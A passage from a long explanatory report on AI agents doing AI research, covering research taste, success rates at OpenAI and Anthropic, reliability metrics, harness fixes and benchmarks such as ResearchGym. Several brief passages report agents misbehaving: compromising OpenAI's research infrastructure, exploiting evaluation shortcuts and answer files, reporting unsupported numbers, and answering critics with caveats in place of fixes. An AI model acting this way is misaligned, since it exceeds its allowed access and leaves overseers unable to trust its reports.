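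The usual automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with these experts. Language models used as judges gave nearly everything a moderately high score and strongly favoured AI-generated hypotheses on novelty. If the Gemini judges had the same bias, they would have scored the agents' papers too high on novelty, and the true gap would be larger than 0.4 points.

AI judges also do poorly when they have to choose between proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, or 48% when it did little reasoning first. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers themselves would score an estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs of proposals, luck could move a score by ten points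 in either direction, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing, but it was probably worse than the researchers.

However, people don't agree much on taste either. *TASTE* reports 77% agreement, but only after its researchers discussed their disagreements and dropped every comparison they weren't strongly confident about. Even experts who agree can be wrong. *rTaste* describes a blind comparison in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the advantage disappeared when researchers later carried out the ideas.

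Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones. Senior scientists were also less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however good they considered it. Expert opinion is therefore an imperfect test of whether agents have taste, because a model could propose a good idea and still get a poor rating.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

A weak idea from one agent would matter less if other agents proposed different ones. But Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of natural science and got similar answers. Prime Intellect also found that almost all the models in the nanoGPT contest proposed similar ideas.

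How much a laboratory can gain by running more agents depends partly on how many different ideas the agents have. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working. If twelve agents each try a different idea, the chance that at least one works is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). If they have only three ideas between them, the chance is 14%.

Bisht and colleagues blame the stage of training that adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. This stage makes models more agreeable, and earlier research found that it also makes their output less varied. An AI critic can't restore the variety, because it can only choose among ideas a model has already produced. In the battery example, Bisht and colleagues expect models to keep returning to a few well-known families of material.

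The evidence for their view is mixed. Bao and colleagues also found that models without a reasoning stage converged on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models produced hypotheses as diverse as those of human authors. The two studies may disagree because they set different tasks. A puzzle from a specific paper gives a model more information than an open request for hypotheses does.

Every model that Bao and colleagues tested, including those that used reasoning, was also much less likely than people to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist, for example that a drug leaves survival unchanged. An agent that seldom considers this possibility may design experiments to measure an effect without first checking that there is one.

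The way people organise a group of agents can also narrow its ideas. In controlled tests during the 936-agent trial, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Giving agents different starting directions, which helped in the weak-to-strong experiment, may be enough to fix this. A program could probably supply such directions, but people wrote them in that experiment.

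### Why is taste hard to train?

Developers train a model to program better by having it attempt millions of tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass a test. They can give far fewer such rewards for research taste, and the evidence that a judgment was right can take decades to arrive. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman observed a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, and he received the Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. A model rewarded for agreeing with experts in 1982 would have learned to dismiss the pattern as an error.

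Quicker judgments are available, but they are noisy. If a label that says which of two ideas is better is right with probability a, the number of labels needed to learn a given pattern grows roughly as

1 / (2a − 1)²

Labels that are right 77% of the time require about 3.4 times as many examples as perfect labels, and labels that are right 60% of the time require 25 times as many. At 50%, no number of examples is enough, because the labels are no better than coin flips.

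Good examples are also scarce, because researchers rarely publish what they tried and abandoned. Bisht and colleagues point out that a model trained on papers is trained on the conclusions but not the failed attempts behind them, and they conclude that such a record can't teach it when to abandon a hypothesis. A chemist may know that a published recipe tends to go wrong, or that several groups have quietly given up on a material, but if nobody has written this down, training on more papers won't supply it.

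### Learning taste from outcomes

Optimists can answer that failures are missing from the literature because people didn't record them, and agents record everything. Bisht and colleagues themselves describe a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failures. The model then outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. The 936 agents have published the code, data and chat logs from their studies, including hundreds whose main hypothesis wasn't supported. That archive could become training material of a kind that human scientists have rarely produced.

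Benchmark results are another source of labels, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) proposed that language models could surpass experts at predicting which of two ideas will perform better, since a model can read far more papers than a person. The conference version describes 6,000 pairs of ideas for training and 1,585 for testing. All the test pairs appeared after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the results. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* collected 11,488 pairs in a similar way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to make such predictions and explain them.

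These pairs come from published papers, so both ideas usually worked well enough for somebody to write them up. An agent choosing its next experiment faces many ideas that would fail completely. The labels are also based only on which idea scored higher on a benchmark, a narrow definition of a better idea.

A model can also learn from people's preferences, despite the noise in them. Bao and colleagues trained a modest-sized model on their scientists' ratings. It outperformed the leading models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists more closely than the scientists agreed with one another. It presumably also learned their preference for familiar hypotheses. Training on preferences can bring a model up to the experts' standard, but it needs to learn from outcomes to identify what the experts overlook.

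Quick experiments may reduce the need for research taste. An agent that can test every idea in five minutes doesn't have to guess which is best. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment worked partly this way. This approach works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones, and sometimes they don't. For example, one of those agents' top methods produced no clear gain on a production model. A quick experiment can also show that an idea works without showing that it is important.

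### Who had the ideas for GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's November report includes interviews about where the ideas behind its newest models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, the same day as the report. For that model, according to Infobae, pretraining researchers instead described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

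The researchers responsible for later stages of training and for safety monitoring reported no such shift. For both models, they credited people with every idea they mentioned.

These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to tell afterwards who came up with an idea in a long conversation. Employees may also want to credit their company's product, or themselves. Still, the pretraining researchers' accounts are evidence that an agent can contribute to important ideas in its own field. They are weaker evidence of taste, because an expert in each conversation could ignore the bad suggestions. Codex could have made ten poor suggestions for every good one and still been credited.

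iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the researchers thought people were still better than agents at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One researcher doubted that this advantage would last, but claimed to be better than the agents for now at telling which ideas deserve attention. That researcher worked on pretraining, the only area where colleagues credited Codex with part of the thinking.

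## Are agents becoming more reliable?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents succeed at real research work. In its November report, it estimated that its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The half-life model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, puts these two gains on one scale. If the success rate on tasks of a given length rises from p₁ to p₂, the half-life grows by a factor of

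log(1/p₁) / log(1/p₂)

By this calculation, the agents' half-life grew by a factor of about 1.9 in seven months on both groups of tasks. On METR's tasks, time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. The model is only an approximation, but on this estimate agents are improving more slowly on OpenAI's research tasks than on METR's benchmark.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two more rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

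| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running a trained model) | 25% |

A laboratory without people would need agents to launch every training run, but OpenAI's agents manage to do this without help only about a third of the time.

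TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives success rates from OpenAI for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In 2024 Owen expected analysis to be one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. The higher rate for analysis than for infrastructure doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a wrong analysis is easier to mistake for a success than a program that crashes.

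### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI described its method in September, when it published an earlier set of success rates. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, the November report uses an updated method, so figures from the two reports are not strictly comparable.

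Dropping the uncertain cases could make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40 tasks, fails at 40 and leaves 20 with an unclear outcome. OpenAI's September method would give a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so the published rates may mostly describe tasks with a definite result.

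People also helped with many of the successes in the September data. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work: monitoring training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and writing inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If half the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 52%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to three-quarters, the rate rises to 66%, although the agents have not improved.

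The overall rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Giving every new model the same set of old tasks would separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks researchers give them.

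### Ramez Naam's reading

Critics drew a much less favourable conclusion from the September report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam pointed out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, and found that July's results were similar to the seven-month average. If the agents had improved steadily, July's results should have been clearly above that average.

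OpenAI, however, reported that success rates generally increased across several groups of tasks over the same seven months. An 80% horizon for a single month is a noisy estimate, so it could miss a modest improvement. Also, on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored the service with tighter restrictions. These changes may have made some tasks harder for the agents, although OpenAI doesn't report such an effect.

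The November figures make it hard to argue that agents are not improving at all. In his November article, Naam describes slow growth in the 80% horizon between June and October, rather than none. By then he was complaining that growth was far slower than forecasters had predicted. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, implied an 80% horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026, roughly 44 times Naam's estimate for that month.

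Agents' success rate on long tasks can double while their 80% horizon barely changes, because the 80% horizon depends almost entirely on short tasks. An agent could become much better at three-hour tasks and still fail one in seven 15-minute tasks. Under the half-life model, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, more than three times Naam's estimate. So task length can't be the only reason OpenAI's agents fail. They probably also fail at some kinds of work no matter how short the task is.

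The improvement on long tasks matters more to a researcher who supervises agents, because each success saves hours. But failures on short tasks are the more serious problem for full autonomy, since a project of several weeks contains hundreds of short tasks.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic instead measures how much of its research work people hand over to Claude. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

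Naam notes that on Anthropic's graph, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. An agent can lead a task and still need several corrections, so the rise in the share of tasks Claude led, from under 1% to 26%, doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The rise suggests that Anthropic's staff find Claude dependable enough to direct a good deal of work under their supervision. The models that rated the tasks may also apply the same standard as Claude for what counts as leading.

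OpenAI's staff have also come to rely heavily on agents that often fail. By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, and the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at OpenAI's list prices. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

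METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures because the data are not public, and Naam writes that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, agents could speed up research this much while people still caught their mistakes.

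### Four kinds of reliability

A success rate combines capability and reliability. To separate the two, a group at Princeton University that includes several members of the team behind the shadow evaluations gave agents the same tasks many times and under varied conditions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench (simulated customer service) and GAIA (questions that take several steps and often a web search). It uses twelve metrics in four groups:

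| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and consume similar resources | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with technical faults, a rearranged environment and reworded instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
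| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | 0.77 to 1.00 |

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The researchers found the same pattern when they added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

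Outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, asks whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all ten runs scores 1. With nine successes it scores 0.64, and with eight it scores 0.36. With five it scores 0, because nobody could predict the result of the next run.

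The preprint used a formula that overestimated the variation between runs, so any task on which an agent's results varied received a score of 0, even if the agent succeeded nine times out of ten. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including a file that contained the correct answer and copies of the benchmark on the web. Neither correction changed their overall conclusion.

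But this metric can make progress look like a loss of reliability. An agent that fails a task in every run also scores 1, because its outcomes are perfectly consistent. If a better model solves that task half the time, the score falls to 0, and it recovers only as the model gets closer to succeeding in every run. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 17% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another that solves 50% scores 0.55. As agents learn to do tasks they used to fail every time, they will at first solve some of them in only some runs, which could explain part of the slow growth in reliability.

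The robustness measure is also limited because most agents already score above 0.9, which leaves little room for improvement whatever happens to accuracy. A small gain in a reliability score therefore can't be compared directly with a large gain in accuracy.

These objections don't apply to the tracker's results on predictability. Princeton distinguishes calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on, for example, 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. An agent that succeeds on 70% of all tasks could achieve this by stating 70% every time, but that would not help a researcher decide which results to check. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The tracker measures it as the probability that an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly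 chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently and has sometimes worsened. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75 for discrimination, and the most accurate agent, which solves 80% of its tasks, scores only 0.54. A person who used that agent's confidence to decide which fifth of its work to check would miss most of the failures.

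Two other results matter for long projects: agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and they used very different amounts of compute on the same task, which makes budgeting hard. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Princeton researchers suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

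Neither benchmark contains research tasks, and the tracker doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or the other models that companies released in the second half of 2026. There are signs of faster progress, at least in reporting. In the benchmark of scientists' follow-up questions, GPT-6 Astra's papers passed on integrity almost twice as often as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model in that comparison, though Astra was also the judge.

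### How reliable does a research agent have to be?

The Princeton researchers argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its work. A coding assistant can be useful with moderate reliability because its user reads the output. For automation, they consider a 90% success rate unacceptable if nobody can predict the failures. For high-stakes autonomous work, they call for success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%.

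Most research doesn't need such a high standard, because researchers can correct a wrong result later. A laboratory can stop checking once an unchecked result wastes less time on average than a check takes. If a check takes two hours, a 99.9% standard is justified only when a wrong result would waste 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. A 99.999% standard would require a loss of 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. A mistaken comparison between two small models rarely causes a loss that large, but a fault in a full-size training run might, and so might wrongly concluding that a powerful model is safe.

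The calculation applies only if someone eventually discovers the error. The harm is greater when nobody does, as can happen when an agent wrongly dismisses a good method.

An agent also has to be more reliable on each step than on the project as a whole. To complete a 1,000-step project 90% of the time, it has to get 99.99% of the steps right, or 99.9% if it repairs nine out of ten errors. Both figures are close to what the Princeton researchers ask for, although they had individual high-stakes tasks in mind.

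Some failures cause harm regardless of how they affect the research. A laboratory can't undo an intrusion into someone's computers the way it can retract a false result. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research environments. When a research agent's actions could cause serious damage, it needs to be as reliable as any other system that could do so, even if many mistakes are tolerable in its experiments.

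### Repairs in the harness

Developers can make agents more reliable without waiting for better models by changing the harness so that software catches or prevents some of the failures. The simplest fix is to relaunch an agent that stops too soon. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) describe how they did this at Nokia Bell Labs, Nokia's research arm.

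At first, the agents were told to "never stop", but they still stalled or repeated old experiments. A separate program that prompted them at intervals was also unreliable. An ordinary script outside the agent worked best. It starts a session and, every time the agent stops, reopens the same session with an instruction to continue experimenting, until a person ends the loop. The decision to continue therefore no longer depends on the model.

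Relaunching an agent solves early stopping but doesn't improve how it uses the time. The harnesses in the GPT-5.6 Sol shadow evaluation and the scientists' follow-up benchmark both relaunched their agents, and the resulting papers still fell short.

External memory (files of instructions, plans and results that the agent can reread) is a remedy for forgetting, but the agent still has to act on the information. It didn't fix the GPT-5.6 Sol paper either, although that agent reread its instructions at every turn. Min and colleagues tested whether written knowledge could improve an agent's ideas. In some of their campaigns, the agents' documentation described three techniques used in the company's best existing system, but none of the agents tried any of them.

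A script can enforce some uses of memory. One of the agents at Nokia Bell Labs often ran the same experiment twice. A harness would prevent this by comparing each new experiment with the log and rejecting exact duplicates, even if the agent didn't consult its notes.

Agents tend to approve their own work, and one remedy is to use reviewers that took no part in it. These reviewers do find serious faults, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that the agents in the shadow evaluations responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. If a reviewer finds 80% of the faults in a paper and the agent properly fixes a quarter of those, 80% of all the faults remain. A perfect reviewer would only reduce this to 75%, while an agent that fixed everything the existing reviewer found would reduce it to 20%.

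A developer can guard against false numbers by requiring every number in a paper to point to an entry in the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for this, which stopped most of the unsupported numbers but left a person with many correct ones to check. It also can't assess whether the experiment behind a number was sensible.

All four remedies work best on failures that a program can detect without understanding the research, such as an agent that has stopped or a number that doesn't match any file.

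### Ten weeks on telecom tickets

The Nokia Bell Labs study also gives an idea of how much human attention an agent needs with such a harness. When something goes wrong in a telephone network, an engineer files a report called a ticket. The agents had to build a system that takes a new ticket and finds an earlier document about the same problem. They had about 250,000 tickets and nearly 300,000 analyses of past faults.

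The main measure was Recall@1, the share of test queries for which the system returns a correct document first. This fixed metric makes the task verifiable, although Min and colleagues call it open-ended, meaning that the agents had many more choices than in Karpathy's autoresearch. Besides the model and its settings, the agents could change how documents are represented and which pairs of documents the model learns from.

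| System | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Single model, designed by people | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Several models combined, designed by people | 0.251 | 0.461 |
| Best system found by an agent | 0.343 | 0.630 |
| The company's best system, designed by people | 0.380 | 0.783 |

The agent's best system used a single model and reached 90% of the score of the company's best. On Recall@10, which counts a success if a correct document is among the first ten, it reached only 80%. The gap probably remains because no agent tried combining several models, generating extra training data, or using a second model to reorder the results.

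The work took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the company's system, and the winning campaign cost around $150 to $200 in model fees. But people had already prepared the data, the code, the evaluation and the earlier systems, and the ten weeks built on what they had learned in the ten months. The winning campaign's 17 experiments needed less than one GPU-week, so most of the ten weeks must have gone on other work, presumably including the harness, which the researchers developed through trial and error.

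The researchers also had to direct the search. Left alone, the agents adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate. To broaden the search, the researchers gave each team of agents its own area, or gave single agents a list of choices about documents and training data. The single agents mostly switched between the listed options and wrote little new code.

Within these limits, many of the agents' choices were arbitrary. One agent increased training from one pass through the data to two without checking whether the model was still improving. Another raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens (pieces of words) without checking how long the documents were. Each guess used up a training run, although looking at the data would have taken only minutes.

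The models also failed in different ways. Cursor's Composer 2.5 was the one that repeated experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to debug the surrounding scripts instead of running experiments. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, was supposed to start and coordinate other agents, but managed this once in dozens of attempts. It often explained how to start the run without starting it. All of the models left much of the available GPU memory unused. Min and colleagues conclude that agents need human "babysitting", though they don't report how many hours it took. In the Dublin project, which also lasted about ten weeks, people spent one or two hours a day watching for breakdowns.

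The eight campaigns they list give some indication of how much results vary from run to run:

| Setup | Model | Told about existing techniques | Experiments | Best Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Composer 2.5 | Yes | 17 | 0.343 |
| Single agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 9 | 0.338 |
| Single agent | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 12 | 0.335 |
| Single agent | GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 13 | 0.324 |
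| Single agent | Composer 2.5 | No | 33 | 0.274 |
| Team | Composer 2.5 | No | 132 | 0.265 |
| Team | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 18 | 0.240 |
| Team | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 4 | 0.204 |

A single agent running Composer 2.5 reached 0.343 in one campaign and 0.274 in another. The only planned difference was the information about existing techniques, which the agent never used, so chance probably explains much of the gap. That gap is almost twice the one between the best agent's system and the company's own. A company that ran only the worse campaign would have concluded that agents were barely better than its older systems.

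Min and colleagues found that neither the choice of model nor the use of teams made a substantial difference. Their own results suggest otherwise for teams, since all three did worse than every agent working alone. One team ran 132 experiments and still finished well below a lone agent that ran nine. The teams started from a smaller text model and rarely proposed replacing it, and this poor starting point may explain the difference better than teamwork does.

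Min and colleagues caution that they studied one task with a few agents, changed several things at once, and didn't test the strongest models available. More capable agents might need less direction. For now, they recommend that people choose what to search and agents do the searching.

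## Is the obstacle reliability, or abilities the agents lack?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, failed at about two-thirds of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They may be able to do all of these tasks but succeed at each only about a third of the time, or they may always succeed at about a third of the tasks and never at the rest. Greater consistency would help only in the first case.

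Running each task several times can show whether an agent lacks reliability or ability. If its best runs reach the required standard but its typical runs don't, the obstacle is reliability. If no run reaches the standard, something else is missing.

The test needs a fair number of runs. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time, so three failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Fifteen failures in a row are much stronger evidence, because even an agent with an 18% chance of success would fail that many times in a row only one time in 20. A single success can also mislead. If scores are noisy, the best of many runs may pass by luck, and if the scoring has a loophole, the best run may be the one that exploited it.

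### One success in fifteen

*ResearchGym*, a benchmark published in February 2026, took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. It left the data, the scoring scripts and the baselines, which are the older methods the paper set out to beat. An agent running GPT-5 had to come up with its own new method. It made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

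One of the 15 attempts beat the strongest baseline. The task was to explain a model's predictions about time series, such as sensor readings. That attempt also outscored the paper's own solution, which the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected as a Spotlight.

| Task and measure | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Strongest baseline | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
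| Time series, first measure | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Time series, second measure | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Matching images to text (recall) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Continual learning (accuracy) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens (F1 score) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (average return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

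The successful run beat the paper's method by 27% on one measure but fell 13% short on the other, so it came out ahead only on the average of the two.

By the best-run test, reliability was the obstacle on the time-series task, because one run reached the standard but the average was far below it. On the other four tasks, no run clearly beat the baseline. The agent came close on matching images to text, where a few more attempts might have been enough. On the last two tasks in the table, its best run scored less than half as much as a method whose code it already had. *ResearchGym*'s description of the overall result as a gap between capability and reliability therefore fits only one or two of the five tasks well.

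More attempts might not have helped much on the other tasks, because the agents kept returning to the same ideas. More than 20 runs on continual learning all took the same approach, adding small trainable parts to the model and penalising changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. On the materials-science task, the paper's solution involved collecting thousands of documents and training a model on them, but the agent always wrote text-matching rules.

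Three runs per task is very few, and one success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. The models are also old, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The benchmark's developers found a similar pattern when they ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex with twice the time and money, each in the harness made by the model's own company, but those models have successors too.

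### Seven newer models

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (both from April 2026), each attempted 36 tasks three times, for a total of 756 runs. In each task, the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately weak program, such as slow GPU code. An automatic verifier scored the result from 0 to 1, using the starting version and an expert's solution as reference points. The tests ended on 10 July, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra.

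The models differed much more in their typical runs than in their best ones. Average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, but when Li and colleagues counted only the best of the three runs on each task, scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. The weaker models could therefore often match the stronger ones but did so less consistently, as one would expect if reliability were the main difference between them.

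But reliability explains less of what the strongest model couldn't do. Taking the best of three runs raised Opus 4.7's score by 0.05, from 0.739 to 0.790, but left it 0.21 below the maximum, a gap about four times the gain. GPT-5.5's score rose by 0.11 and was still 0.23 below the maximum. Taking the best of 30 runs might close some of the remaining gap, but inconsistency between runs doesn't seem to account for most of it.

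Better harnesses can make good runs more common without making the best runs much better. When Li and colleagues moved GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code from a shared harness to the harnesses their developers had built, average scores rose by 0.02 and 0.06, while best-of-three scores barely changed.

Original work was rare even among the best runs. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 categorize the highest-scoring solution for each model and task, 252 in all. Only three (1.2%) used a new approach, while 111 added several established techniques to a standard method and 16 exploited a shortcut in the evaluation. The three new approaches came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, none of which had the highest scores. Kimi's solution, for example, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how objects were moving and correcting the errors.

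Almost none of the best runs produced a new method, which suggests that the agents lacked something other than reliability. However, the tasks rewarded only a high score, and an established technique is usually the safer way to get one. Li and colleagues also chose the solutions by score, so they would have missed an original idea in a slightly lower-scoring run. People reviewed only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had flagged as new, so they couldn't catch any new ones it had overlooked.

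### Is bad judgment a kind of unreliability?

One run in *ResearchGym* shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job and monitored its log, which stopped growing at 12:57. The job had crashed, but the agent kept waiting and checked the log at least six times over the next eight hours. It noted that the timestamp was stuck but supposed that the computer was buffering the output.

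This agent's failure could count as unreliability, since the agent usually notices crashes, or as a lack of the judgment to question its own explanation. Critics of the reliability view object that its supporters stretch "unreliability" to cover cases like this. If every bad decision counts as unreliability, the claim that reliability is the main obstacle can't be wrong, and it no longer helps developers decide what to fix.

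Supporters can reply that judgment is a skill that agents apply inconsistently. In its one successful run, the GPT-5 agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from its errors. In other runs, the same model spent hours tuning methods that had never worked. Since the model showed good judgment at least once, developers could try to make it do so more often, for example by training it on its better runs.

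Researchers can settle this by applying the best-run test to single decisions as well as whole projects. They could stop an agent when it has to choose its next experiment, and have it make that choice many times. Suppose it picks the better of two experiments 60% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 choices will be right 75% of the time, and its judgment is merely inconsistent. But if it always chooses correctly for 60% of the pairs and always wrongly for the rest, voting won't help, because its judgment on the remaining pairs is consistently bad.

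No one seems to have run this experiment on research agents, but the existing evidence suggests that they often choose poor approaches consistently. The continual-learning runs all settled on one template, and all five runs in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues had similar weaknesses. Reliability is consistency at work an agent can do, so it is misleading to call these consistently poor choices unreliability. The term better describes slips such as a crashed job or a miscounted seed, which the same agent avoids in other runs.

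### Taste, verification, learning or compute?

If something other than reliability is missing, there are at least four candidates. Researchers have tried supplying, or at least improving, each of them:

| Suspected obstacle | What researchers supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | The main idea of the paper's own method (*ResearchGym*) | No finished result beat the paper's baseline |
| Verification | A perfect choice among eight attempts (OWE-Bench) | About 13 points out of 100 more than a random attempt |
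| Learning | Lessons from an earlier task (Li and colleagues) | Average scores changed by between −0.02 and +0.09 |
| Compute | Much faster GPUs (ResearchArena) | The average review score fell from 4.50 to 4.26 |

The scales differ, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. None of the four was enough by itself.

Bisht and colleagues argue that agents lack taste, so people still have to choose the problems. In *ResearchGym*, however, GPT-5 did poorly even when it planned the right approach. On the reinforcement-learning task, its plan described the suggested method correctly, but the part meant to generate extra training data never produced any. It scored 71, against 4,102 for the paper's method. The benchmark's developers concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than having them.

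That conclusion may no longer hold. In the later tests by Li and colleagues, the agents' new versions usually ran and gave correct results, and all seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for execution. If agents can carry out most plans, the quality of the plans matters more. Some evidence suggests that taste is improving too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of people and Claude on decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own models, though, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

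Stroebl and colleagues showed that retries achieve little when the verifier is flawed, which is the argument for verification. But even a perfect verifier can only choose from the work agents have produced. It would have rejected all 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, since none met the scientists' standard.

A person who spends months on a project gets better at it, but a model's weights usually stay the same throughout. Li and colleagues argue that agents need better ways to select, check and revise what they learn as they work. To measure how much agents already learn within a project, they stopped runs about halfway through. They let one copy of the agent continue normally and gave a fresh copy the same program with the notes and code comments deleted. For six of the seven models, the experienced copy's next version scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on average than the fresh copy's. For the seventh,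 Kimi, it scored 0.01 lower on average because a few unfinished versions scored zero.

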